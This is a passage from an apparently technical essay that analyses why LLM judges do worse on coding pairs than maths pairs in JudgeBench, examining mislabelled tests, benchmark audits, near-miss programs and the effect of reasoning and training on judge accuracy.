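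Over-strict tests produce the opposite error. If a test requires something the problem doesn't, a correct program gets the label "incorrect", and a judge that accepts it seems to have made a false acceptance. If this happened to 5% of the 500 programs labelled "incorrect", the perfect judge would be marked wrong on another 25 programs and score 93.5%. *CodeContests+* (2025) measures both errors by running each contest problem's tests on 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions and counting how many of each the tests label correctly. It reports that an earlier collection, CodeContests, contained many incorrect tests.

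### Pairs with no right choice

In pairwise judging, when the tests miss a bug in a program labelled "correct", both programs in the pair are faulty. If 8% of the programs labelled "correct" are faulty, then 8 pairs in 100 have no right choice. Suppose a perfect judge sees each pair in both orders and guesses at random each time neither program is correct. It scores 96% if researchers average the two orders, and 94% if it must choose the labelled program in both. If it calls a tie both times instead, it scores 92% under JudgeBench's rule, which counts two ties as a mistake. It may lose no points if it prefers the program with the rarer bug, since that will usually be the one that passed the tests.

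Over-strict tests produce pairs in which both programs are correct, which affects the score in the same way. Occasionally both errors occur in one pair and the labels are reversed, so a perfect judge is always marked wrong. At error rates of 8% and 5%, this would happen in only 0.4% of pairs.

The way researchers select pairs can make wrong labels more common. Tan and colleagues kept only the problems that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Suppose GPT-4o could never solve 140 of the 300 or so coding problems. With perfect tests, all its programs for those problems would fail, and the problems would be excluded. If the tests passed some faulty programs for 5% of the 140, seven problems would appear to have mixed results and be kept. The resulting seven false pairs would make up a sixth of JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs.

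For maths, the same rule tends to remove problems with wrong answer keys, because GPT-4o's answers will usually all fail to match a wrong key. Tan and colleagues used a second model to catch formatting slips, but it is unlikely to have found many code bugs that the tests had missed.

### How often contest tests accept faulty programs

Researchers have known for years that small test suites let faulty programs through. HumanEval, an early collection of short Python tasks, averaged fewer than eight tests per problem. In 2023 the EvalPlus project added more. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes how EvalPlus added model-written inputs and altered versions of existing inputs, filtered out illegal ones, and took the expected outputs from reference solutions. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that the pass rate dropped by 15% with 80 times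 as many tests. This matters for RM-Bench because its code tasks come from an extended version of HumanEval.

Harder collections have the same weakness. *OJBench* (2025), a set of competition problems, reports that every model's score, including that of the reasoning model o4-mini, fell as the number of tests grew.

The most relevant figures concern LiveCodeBench, where JudgeBench got its coding problems. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* reports that, among model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests, LeetCode's own judging system found errors in 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. These rates are far above the 8% in the example, but they may not apply to JudgeBench, whose problems come from three sites and include easy ones.

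LiveCodeBench can also be too strict. *GVS5H* (2026) points out that the benchmark compares a program's output with a single stored answer even when the problem allows several. LiveCodeBench's own list of known faults includes eleven such problems.

*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2026) presents UOJ-Bench, a test set built largely from incorrect programs that passed a contest site's tests. The Universal Online Judge (UOJ) is a Chinese site where users can try to make each other's accepted programs fail by submitting an input, called a hack. The site checks that the input is valid, gets the expected output from a reference solution, and runs the accepted program on the input. If the program fails, the site adds the input to the problem's tests and reruns every program that had a full score.

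The harder part of UOJ-Bench contains 1,046 programs that had passed the standard tests before a user found a counterexample. Xu and colleagues included at most ten per problem. They left out counterexamples that depended on randomness, counterexamples that users submitted against their own programs, and programs that no longer fail on the site's current hardware. The easier part contains 479 programs that failed the standard tests.

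To study repairs, Xu and colleagues also matched 216 faulty programs of the harder kind with fixes by the same users and sorted the faults by type. Some programs failed on boundary cases, such as numbers too large for a variable to hold, and others had careless mistakes such as swapped variables. In a third group, the whole algorithm was wrong but happened to pass most tests. A judge that correctly judged one of these algorithms wrong would have disagreed with the original label.

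The 1,046 programs show that such faults exist, but not how common they are. UOJ handles about 100,000 submissions a year, and users attack only some of them. Xu and colleagues therefore collected another 5,060 programs that still had full scores after the inputs from all earlier hacks were added to the tests. The open model GPT-OSS-120B, given many attempts, found counterexamples for more than 10% of them. The rate for the whole site is probably lower, because the sample favoured problems with many past hacks. But the model will also have missed some faults, so the true share within the sample is probably higher.

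Other contest data also suggest that hidden bugs are common. *Codehacks* (2025) counts 393,382 successful hacks among about a million attempts on Codeforces. Contestants choose to hack programs that look suspicious, and many of these had passed only a preliminary set of tests. *CodeHacker* (2026) found about 6,000 programs in the improved CodeContests+ collection whose original labels did not match their test results.

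### Fixes that fail for using the wrong name

Tests from real software projects often make the opposite error, rejecting correct code, because programmers write them to check one particular change rather than every change that would solve the problem.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the reasoning model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. The tests required specific implementation details in 35.5% of the tasks, and checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention in 18.8%.

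One task is to make a diagram tool read Python type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working fix that uses another name fails. Another task describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time. A judge that reads only the description and the patch can't detect either requirement.

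OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, where over-strict tests are most likely to turn up. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of larger tasks, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Panels of five engineers put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Tests that missed incomplete fixes were the main problem in only 4.1% of tasks by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Most of the other broken tasks had over-strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions, any of which can make a correct fix fail.

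Other audits give different totals. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an independent audit that estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, though a repaired task may not have produced wrong labels.

A broken task doesn't mislabel every patch, either. The best model passed 80.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, so it must have passed at least a quarter of the tasks that OpenAI's agents called broken. Memory may help models pass some over-strict tests. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced it.

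### Are the hidden tests complete?

Software tests also accept faulty fixes. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) reported that 12.5% of one GPT-4 agent's fixes on SWE-bench Verified were incorrect. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a later project that wrote stronger tests for the 30 best submissions to that benchmark. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

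*TestJack* (2026) gives an example from the Open Library website. The task is to move readers' notes from one book record to another without losing any that conflict with existing notes. The correct fix leaves the conflicting notes where they are and moves the rest. The official test creates only one note and one conflict, so it cannot check whether notes that don't conflict would move, and one attempt passed it with a shortcut.

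*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) checked how often this happens across SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. For each passing patch, a second model tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the original programmer's fix would pass. Only 58.2% of the 500 tasks had a patch that also survived this check.

Of the 425 patches that passed the original tests, the audit rejected 134, or 31.5%. (The paper gives 26.8% as the share of passing patches, but that is the share of all 500 tasks.) Some of the 134 may be correct. If the bug report doesn't specify what should happen on some input, two correct fixes can behave differently on it, and the audit would count the new one as faulty.

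Another experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that unclear requirements cause many of these differences. Each task had a formal specification. For a chart that cuts off part of a histogram, the specification requires the plotted area to contain every point and each side to touch one. When Claude received such a specification and had to prove that its code met it, its average pass rate was 94.2%, only 0.9 points lower than on the tests alone. With exact requirements, code that passed the tests was nearly always provably correct. However, the proofs depend on the specifications, which models wrote and other models checked.

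Repairing the tests can change a program's label without any change to the program. In *Longtail-SWE* (2026), the original tests for one task required software to store a piece of text in a particular form. After the authors removed that requirement, three previously failing patches passed. They also added missing cases to another task's tests, which caused a previously passing patch to fail.

These rates matter for judges of software patches, such as SWE-RM, whose scores depend on labels from tests like these. We can't apply the rates to JudgeBench, because contest problems have more exact requirements and their tests usually check only the output.

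### Weak tests also flatter the solver

More surprisingly, JudgeBench found that models did better at writing programs than at judging them. Bugs that the tests miss distort this comparison, since they can lower a judge's score and they also raise the solver's by giving it credit for faulty programs.

We can estimate the second effect by removing a share of each solver's passes. The table uses 8%, as in the example above, and 20%, the rate at which LeetCode found errors on medium problems.

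| Model | Programs that passed, of 42 | Truly correct if 8% were faulty | Truly correct if 20% were faulty | Pairs judged correctly, of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 28.5 | 24.8 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37 | 34.0 | 29.6 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28 | 25.8 | 22.4 | 21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27 | 24.8 | 21.6 | 11 |

If the rate were 20%, GPT-4o would be no better at solving the coding problems than at judging them, even without correcting its score as a judge. The difference would almost disappear for Llama 3.1 405B and shrink to about 3 problems for Claude. Gemini would still do much worse as a judge. Nobody has published a recheck of the programs, so the true rate could be far lower than 20%. But weak tests could undermine the reversal between judging and solving more easily than it appears.

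### Answer keys are wrong too

If maths labels had as many errors as code labels, those errors would lower judges' scores in maths too and would not widen the gap. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) audited Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician read every problem twice. The team edited 647 of them (14.6%) and set aside 247 as unsuitable for checking against an answer key, including 115 that asked for a proof and 61 that depended on an image.

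The 14.6% is not the share of problems with wrong answers, because many of the edits fixed formatting or removed clutter, and the audit did not set out to check the answer keys. Some faults would still have produced wrong labels. For example, one problem asked for the perimeter of a missing figure. GPT-5 replied that it needed the figure, and the judge marked this wrong because the key was 23.

In the opposite case, the judge gave undeserved credit for a right value. The problem asked for the smallest positive integer that appeared in none of the problem statements at a 2023 competition. Nobody could work this out without the question papers, but GPT-5 gave the right number and the judge marked it correct.

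Ballon and colleagues then compared Omni-Judge, the collection's original judge, with GPT-5 mini on the 4,181 remaining problems. Both judges had the answer key and only had to decide whether a model's final answer matched it. The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, or 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where neither the problem nor its key was at fault.

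Most of Omni-Judge's mistakes were failures to recognise equivalent answers. In one case, the answer in the key was the sum of the smaller of n + 1 − i and 2i − 1 for every i from 1 to n. GPT-5 had simplified this to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. The two formulas always agree (for n = 4 both give 7), but Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because it looked different.

The choice of judge barely affected GPT-5's overall accuracy, even though 338 individual verdicts changed, evidently because errors in the two directions cancelled out. In a test of judges, each of those errors would matter because every candidate's label has to be right.

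In 11 of the 100 cases, the key was wrong or incomplete. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key listed four pairs, none with a number above 3, but 9 and 2 also work, because 17 divides 85. If the sample is representative, the disagreements contain about 37 bad keys, or roughly 1% of the 4,181 problems. The true share is higher if both judges accepted other bad keys without disagreeing.

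Other maths and science collections have similar problems. *ODSA* (2026) notes that some questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many subjects, have flawed statements or wrong answer keys, which led other researchers to release an audited subset of 668 questions.

A maths solution can also reach the right final value through faulty working. A judge that rejects the solution for its errors is marked wrong, just as a judge of code is when it rejects a program for a bug that the tests missed. But a judge of maths, unlike a judge of code, can avoid this by checking only the final value.

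### Could wrong labels produce a gap of 15 points?

Suppose GPT-4o was really just as good at judging both subjects, and its whole gap of 15.5 points came from coding pairs with no right choice. The number of such pairs we would need depends on how often GPT-4o got credit for them by luck. If it got credit for a share r, the share of bad pairs is

15.5 / (75 − r)

where 75 is GPT-4o's score in maths and r is also in percent.

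| On pairs with no right choice, GPT-4o... | r | Share of bad pairs needed | Bad pairs, of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| never gets credit | 0 | 21% | 9 |
| guesses afresh at each showing | 25 | 31% | 13 |
| keeps to one choice, which matches the label half the time | 50 | 62% | 26 |

The two lowest of these shares, 21% and 31%, are within the range that LeetCode's checks found for medium and hard problems. On those figures alone, wrong labels could account for a gap of 15 points.

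Other results in JudgeBench make this unlikely, because o3-mini's best score in coding was perfect. If 13 of the 42 labels had been arbitrary, a judge that kept to one choice on each pair would match all 13 by luck only about once in 8,000 tries. Some programs labelled "correct" may still have hidden bugs, but o3-mini could evidently tell which program in each pair was better, so the pairs are a fair test for GPT-4o as well.

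Wrong labels also don't explain the reward models' lower scores in coding. The best reward model scored 84% in maths and 50% in coding, and guessing on bad pairs would give it 50% on average. For bad pairs alone to lower its score from 84% to 50%, all 42 coding pairs would have to be bad. Even allowing for chance, more than half would have to be.

Wrong labels should lower the best judges' accuracy most, but in JudgeBench the best judges had no gap, while several of the weaker ones had a large one. This also suggests that label errors did not cause most of the gap. They may have added a few points to the gap in simple accuracy, and could have added considerably more to the reversal between judging and solving.

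### Near misses

Unmatched difficulty is harder to rule out. Most of the solvers in JudgeBench did better on its coding problems than on its maths problems. This may have made the code harder to judge, even though easier problems would seem to help the judge. When a model can usually solve a problem, its failed attempts may be nearly right, with one slip in an otherwise sound program. Its attempts at problems beyond its ability are more likely to go wrong in obvious ways.

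In coding, a near miss is a program that passes almost every test but still counts as incorrect. Near misses may matter less in maths, because a judge that solves the problem itself and gets 128 can reject an answer of 129 as easily as one of 5,000.

The share of near misses among the incorrect programs can change a judge's score a great deal. For example, a judge might reject 90% of the programs that fail most tests but only 50% of near misses. It would reject 82% of all incorrect programs if near misses made up a fifth of them, but only 58% if they made up four-fifths. That 24-point drop, caused only by the change in the mix of programs, is larger than the average gap between maths and code among the ordinary models in JudgeBench.

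Some newer test sets control this mix. Deng and colleagues divided their incorrect programs into five bands by official score, from programs that failed most tests to near misses, and gave each band an equal share of the harder part of the set. They also chose programs with different structures so that no single mistake would dominate. *VIBEPASS* (2026) gives priority to faulty programs that pass the most tests, which makes its set harder. JudgeBench has no such control, so its pairs could lean toward either programs that fail most tests or near misses.

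The share of tests a program passes is an imperfect measure of how subtle its bug is. The largest-sum program would pass nearly every test in a suite of random lists. If half the lists contained only negative numbers, the same program would fail half the tests and look badly broken.

Near misses are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the programs in CodeJudge-Eval had a wide variety of faults and models from 2024 did poorly on them too.

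### What a matched comparison would hold equal

A fair comparison would start with maths and coding problems that the same models solve equally often. Matching them would require better tests for the programs, since weak tests make coding problems look easier than they are. Researchers would also have to check the answer keys and drop any pair in which the candidates turned out to be both right or both wrong.

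The problems should also be equally new to the models. Xu and colleagues found that models wrote correct programs less often for recent problems than for older ones of similar difficulty, probably because they remembered some of the older solutions. The models' success at finding faults in other people's programs did not show the same drop. Old problems can therefore inflate a model's score for solving problems without inflating its score for judging solutions.

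Matching the incorrect candidates is the hardest part, because bugs and algebra mistakes have no common scale. Researchers could ask experts in each subject to find the errors under the same time limit, then match candidates by how often the experts succeed. They could also leave the maths problems unchanged and report judges' accuracy on code separately for each band of test scores. If ordinary models still did worse on programs that fail most of their tests than on wrong maths answers, near misses could not explain that gap.

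## Fourth explanation: the judges reasoned too little

The gap between maths and coding on JudgeBench disappeared or reversed when the judges were reasoning models. Ordinary models had judged the same coding pairs badly, so the improvement must have come from the judges. Ordinary models may have done worse on code because judging a program takes more reasoning than judging a maths answer, and these models reasoned too little.

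### What more reasoning lets a judge do

Jiang and colleagues illustrate CodeJudgeBench with a small problem about lists. The program has to find the highest number of times that any value appears, then add up the counts of all the values that appear that often. In the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, only the value 3 appears three times, so the answer is 3. In 4, 4, 1, 1, 2, 2, all three values appear twice, so the answer is 6. The incorrect candidate works like this:

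```python
def most_common_total(items):
    counts = Counter(items)
    top = max(counts.values())
    total = 0
    for c in counts.values():
        if c != top:
            total += c
    return total
```

Here `counts` holds the count of each value, and `top` is the highest count. The loop should add the counts that equal `top`, but it uses `!=` ("is not equal to"), so it adds all the others.

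A judge might start by tracing the first list. The counts are 1, 2 and 3, so the program leaves out the 3, adds 1 and 2, and returns 3. This happens to be the right answer, so a judge that stopped here would accept the program. If it also tried a list in which every value is equally common, it would find the bug. On 4, 4, 1, 1, 2, 2 the program leaves out every count and returns 0 instead of 6. The judge could also write its own solution, notice that the solution has `==` where the program has `!=`, and look for a list on which the two return different answers.

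An ordinary model usually writes too little to take all these steps. Jiang and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' better performance to checking their own work, though they did not measure which steps helped.

Writing a solution first is apparently not enough. Jiang and colleagues told all the general-purpose judges to do so, and the ordinary ones still chose the right program less than 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Many of their own solutions were probably wrong, because the problems were hard. Thinking of test inputs is not enough either. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon et al. (2026) altered programs in five programming languages without changing what the programs do. These changes raised or lowered every judge's scores, even when the judge had to write test cases before scoring. A test case helps only if the judge correctly works out what the program does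 with it.

### A larger and harder set of code pairs

CodeJudgeBench contains 5,352 pairs of candidate responses based on LiveCodeBench problems published between May 2023 and April 2025, and the judges cannot run any code. Seven models wrote the candidates, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, which are far stronger than GPT-4o, the model that wrote the responses in JudgeBench's main set.

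In 2,103 of the pairs, the judge chooses between two programs for a problem. In another 2,409, it also sees a faulty program with its error message and chooses between two attempts to repair it. The remaining 840 are pairs of tests, each with an input and an expected output, and the judge picks the test whose expected output is right. Jiang and colleagues tested 26 judges, 17 of them reasoning models, and did not allow ties. These are the results for ten of them.

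| Judge | Type | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | reasoning | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | reasoning | 66.3% | 70.9% | 65.7% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | ordinary, trained to judge | 59.5% | 59.3% | 49.2% |
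| Self-Taught-70B | ordinary, trained to judge | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ordinary | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | reward model for code | 57.8% | 51.5% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | ordinary | 53.2% | 57.9% | 53.3% |

In code generation, the weakest reasoning model scored 64.2%, while the best of the other judges scored 59.5%. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, beat specially trained judges with 70 billion by about 12 points in both code generation and repair. Its advantage nearly vanished in judging tests, where it scored only 4 points above guessing and below both reward models for code.

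The low scores on tests are a little surprising, because a test contains a single expected output that the judge can work out and compare, much as it can with a maths answer. But to work out that output, the judge has to carry out the whole task by hand on the given input, and one slip can make the result wrong. Jiang and colleagues offer other reasons: training data contains fewer tests than programs, and the judge has no code or error message to help it.

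All the judges that Jiang and colleagues compared across test sets did much worse on the new code-generation pairs than on JudgeBench's coding pairs from 2024. In an earlier version of the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 95% on JudgeBench to 82% on the new pairs, Claude 4 Opus from 98% to 77%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 93% to 68%. The JudgeBench figures cover 73 pairs, which matches the total of the 42 coding pairs written by GPT-4o and the 31 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

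### Reasoning, or simply better models?

The reasoning models in this comparison are mostly newer than the ordinary ones, and their developers may have improved them in other ways. However, some of the judges are closely related models, and comparing those is fairer.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are the same size and come from the same family. Developers trained the first on a huge amount of code and the second to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was the better judge by 8 points in code generation (67.1% against 58.9%) and by 15 points on tests. Training on reasoning evidently helped more with judging programs than extra training on code.

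Training a model to solve problems can also make it a better judge. Nvidia made AceReason-Nemotron-14B from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by reinforcement learning, first on maths problems and then on coding problems. Its judging score rose from 64.2% to 72.9% on code generation and from 61.0% to 74.8% on tests, though nobody had trained it to judge. We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the maths training.

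Training specifically for judging was less effective. RM-R1-32B is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with further training to write its own grading criteria and compare two answers. It scored about 1 point lower than the original model in code generation, 6 lower in repair and 8 lower on tests. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the data used to train judges contain too little code and too much about general human preferences. The Skywork judges in JudgeBench, which improved in maths but not reliably in coding, may have had the same problem.

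### Order, author and comments

A judge that worked out what each program does would give the same verdict whichever program came first, but most of these judges' verdicts changed with the order. AceReason-Nemotron-14B chose the correct program 66% of the time when it came first and 80% when it came second, the largest difference in the study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour the second candidate in all three tasks. Qwen3-32B's preference depended on the task. Putting the correct program in one position raised its accuracy by about 10 points in code generation but lowered it by about 12 in repair.

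Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent, scoring 80% and 83% in the two orders, or 82% on average. Under JudgeBench's stricter rule, it would score between 63% and 80%, depending on how often its mistakes in the two orders fell on the same pairs. The 2024 results used that rule, so the 82% is too high to compare directly with them.

The judges also judged some models' programs more accurately than others'. In the earlier version of the study, Jiang and colleagues compared eight judges on programs by three models, using only problems common to all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pairs correctly, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and 70% of its own. All eight judges did best on Claude's programs, and seven did worst on Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

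Jiang and colleagues suggest that coding style or formatting may influence the judges. It seems at least as likely that stronger coding models make subtler mistakes, even on the same problem. All eight judges again did worst on tests written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supports this second possibility because a test is only an input and an output, leaving little room for style.

Style and explanation have some influence. Jiang and colleagues gave 12 judges the programs in three forms: without comments, with comments, and with the full reply in which the solver explained its program. Average accuracy was 69.3%, 70.3% and 71.4%. The differences are small, but RM-R1-32B improved from 55.9% to 65.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs when it was given the full reply instead of bare code. The full reply slightly lowered the overall accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest judge, from 82.0% to 80.6%.

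An explanation can help a judge understand what the solver was trying to do, but the judge may accept it without checking that the code matches. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,279 questions about what programs do and found that the models often rely on the natural-language text around the code as a shortcut. Jiang and colleagues' July 2026 version of CodeJudgeBench, published at the ACL language-processing conference, adds tests with renamed variables and misleading comments. It again covers 26 judges, and all of them were noticeably unstable under these changes.

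Judges also often fail to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones when they score each program separately. When Jiang and colleagues had ten open reasoning models score programs from 1 to 5, the correct and incorrect programs got the same score about half the time. When QwQ-32B's scores differed, they usually favored the correct program: it scored higher in 46% of pairs and lower in 7%. The rest were ties. Breaking them at random would give QwQ-32B an accuracy of 69%, compared with 77% when it saw both programs together.

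The errors add up when a judge has to choose among several programs. In another test, the solver wrote five programs for each problem, and the judge got credit only if it preferred a correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 82% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs but only 42% on its own. AceReason-Nemotron-14B did worse than Qwen3-14B, although the two had similar scores on single pairs. Jiang and colleagues think this is probably because AceReason strongly prefers whichever program it sees second.

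### Training a selector on maths and on code

If weak reasoning and training caused the gap, suitable training should improve judging in both subjects. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, a very small reasoning model. In their study, a selector reads all the candidates together, reasons about them, and picks the best one.

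They trained one copy of the model on maths and another on code. Each training example had up to 16 candidates, of which at least one and at most half were correct. They rewarded each copy for selecting a correct candidate. The labels came from an automatic comparison of final answers in maths and from test suites in code.

Toshniwal and colleagues then had the selectors choose among eight candidates for each problem in three maths contests and a recent part of LiveCodeBench. Three sizes of Qwen3 wrote the candidates. These are the results on candidates from the smallest model.

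| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate at random | 45.4% | 37.9% | 25.0% | 33.5% |
| Untrained 1.7B selector | 48.8% | 38.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| 1.7B selector trained on maths | 65.0% | 54.2% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| 1.7B selector trained on code | 57.1% | 44.6% | 26.3% | 36.8% |
| Untrained 8B selector | 65.8% | 55.4% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
| Perfect selector | 70.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 45.6% |

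Training on maths raised accuracy in the maths contests by about 10 to 16 points, while training on code raised accuracy in code by only 2. The maths-trained selector was practically as good at code as the code-trained one, which was much worse than the maths-trained selector at maths.

A perfect selector would gain more in maths than in code, so the raw improvements are not quite comparable. A fairer measure is the share of the possible gain that a selector achieves. This is calculated as in JETTS, but starting from a random candidate instead of the greedy answer. The shares are as follows, with the three maths contests averaged.

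| Selector | 1.7B candidates: maths / code | 4B candidates: maths / code | 8B candidates: maths / code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 1.7B | 7% / 10% | 11% / 0% | 25% / −2% |
| 1.7B trained on maths | 63% / 25% | 63% / 10% | 73% / 5% |
| 1.7B trained on code | 26% / 28% | 31% / 5% | 36% / 7% |
| Untrained 8B | 69% / 64% | 62% / 29% | 73% / 22% |
| Majority vote on the final answer | 43% / – | 50% / – | 52% / – |

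The maths contests have only 90 problems in all, so small differences in those columns mean little. Trained selectors still clearly got most of the possible gain in maths, but very little of it in code when the candidates came from stronger models.

Toshniwal and colleagues give two reasons. Test suites produce noisy labels, which makes the reward less reliable than in maths. Selecting code also involves more factors, including the algorithm, edge cases, running time and implementation details.

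Noisy rewards could explain why training on code helped so little in either subject, but not the results of the untrained 8B selector, which never learned from them. That selector did almost as well in code as in maths on programs from the smallest solver, but much worse on programs from the two larger ones. Noise in LiveCodeBench's own labels may account for some of that difference.

The wider demands of code fit these results better. When the candidates came from stronger models, the 8B selector's share of the possible gain fell from 64% to 22% in code but stayed between 62% and 73% in maths. Stronger models probably avoid the obvious bugs, so the remaining ones show up only on well-chosen inputs. The selector's size also seems to matter more in code. Training made the 1.7B selector almost as good as the untrained 8B one in maths, but left it well behind in code on all three sets of candidates.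 Perhaps the small model already had the ability needed to select maths answers and only had to learn to use it, but was too weak to follow the programs.

A selector that sees eight maths solutions can also count how often each final answer occurs, a clue that Toshniwal and colleagues leave out of their explanation. Choosing the most common answer, without judging the solutions, achieves about half of the possible gain. During maths training, the model may have learned partly to favour answers that several solutions share.

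The maths-trained selector must have learned more than that, though. On HMMT 2025, with candidates from the smallest solver, majority voting scored 25%, no better than picking a candidate at random, while the selector scored 36%. Its improvement on code, where there are no answers to count, also suggests that it learned something about comparing arguments.

Even recent reasoning judges rely heavily on final values in maths. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes what happened when researchers altered a number in the middle of a solution. Three judges accepted the altered solutions about as often as the originals, at least 92% of the time. For two of the three, a wrong final answer cut acceptance by 47 to 98 percentage points, depending on the problem set. Better scores in maths therefore do not always reflect better checking.

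### Harder programs bring the failures back

Reasoning clearly improves judges of code. The objection is that the judges fail again on harder programs, so more reasoning may only raise the difficulty at which they fail. Jiang and colleagues' earlier version sorts its 1,011 code-generation pairs by the difficulty of the original contest problem.

| Judge | Easy (72 pairs) | Medium (442 pairs) | Hard (497 pairs) |
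|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 84.4% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91.0% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 74.0% | 67.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (ordinary) | 65.3% | 60.0% | 55.6% |

All four judges got worse as the problems got harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still 22 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the hard problems, so reasoning helped there too, but many more mistakes remained than on the easy ones.

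The current version of CodeJudgeBench reports a steeper drop, from 98.9% to 62.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it defines a pair as hard when few of the strong judges got it right, which guarantees low scores on hard pairs. Pairs with wrong labels would also end up in that group, because strong judges would disagree with the label. The sorting by contest difficulty is better evidence that reasoning judges struggle with harder code.

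Neither version includes maths, so the drop does not show that the gap between code and maths returns. Judges also struggle with harder maths. Claude Sonnet 4, the second-best judge on CodeJudgeBench, accepted 65 of the 158 flawed solutions in Hard2Verify.

A problem can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the bug. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) varied how close the incorrect programs were to being correct. They had eight open models write programs for 4,903 contest problems, excluding problems whose tests often mislabelled known submissions. The judge saw two to five programs, exactly one of which passed every test. The incorrect programs passed at most half of the tests in the easy comparisons and 70% to 90% in the hard ones. Guessing would score about 32% on either.

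Venkatkrishna and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train judges of three sizes, with or without long reasoning, for the same number of steps. They also varied how many tokens a judge could generate during training. The table gives the results for the largest size, 14 billion parameters.

| Kind of reasoning | Token limit in training | Easy comparisons | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary explanation | 4,096 | 63.5% | 44.2% |
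| long reasoning | 4,096 | 73.2% | 54.6% |
| long reasoning | 8,192 | 78.4% | 61.7% |
| long reasoning | 16,384 | 88.0% | 66.8% |

Long reasoning raised scores by about 10 points under the same token limit, and a higher limit added another 12 to 15. This is the most direct evidence that these judges did badly because they reasoned too little. However, the gap between easy comparisons and near misses was 19 points for the judge without long reasoning and 21 points for the judge with the most. Reasoning improved scores on both by similar amounts, so it did not reduce the extra difficulty of near misses.

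For the smaller judges, more reasoning stopped helping on near misses. When the limit rose from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter judge improved from 65.0% to 74.8% on easy comparisons but stayed at 53% on near misses. Changing the training method did not help much either. The 14-billion-parameter judge scored between 65% and 68% on near misses when trained with three other methods that kept the long reasoning.

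These judges had trained only on easy comparisons, which never required them to find a rare bug in an otherwise correct program. Venkatkrishna and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of easy comparisons and these near misses. Their largest judge was still improving on near misses at the highest token limit they tried, so a bigger judge with a higher limit would probably do better.

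## Do judges overlook real bugs or report bugs that are not there?

If judges fail mainly because bugs appear only on unusual inputs, most of their mistakes should be false acceptances. A judge that doesn't check a list of negative numbers will accept the faulty largest-sum program, but that oversight shouldn't make it reject the corrected one. If judges fail because they misread the problem or can't follow the code, they should reject many correct programs too. Only single-answer judging can show which mistake is more common.

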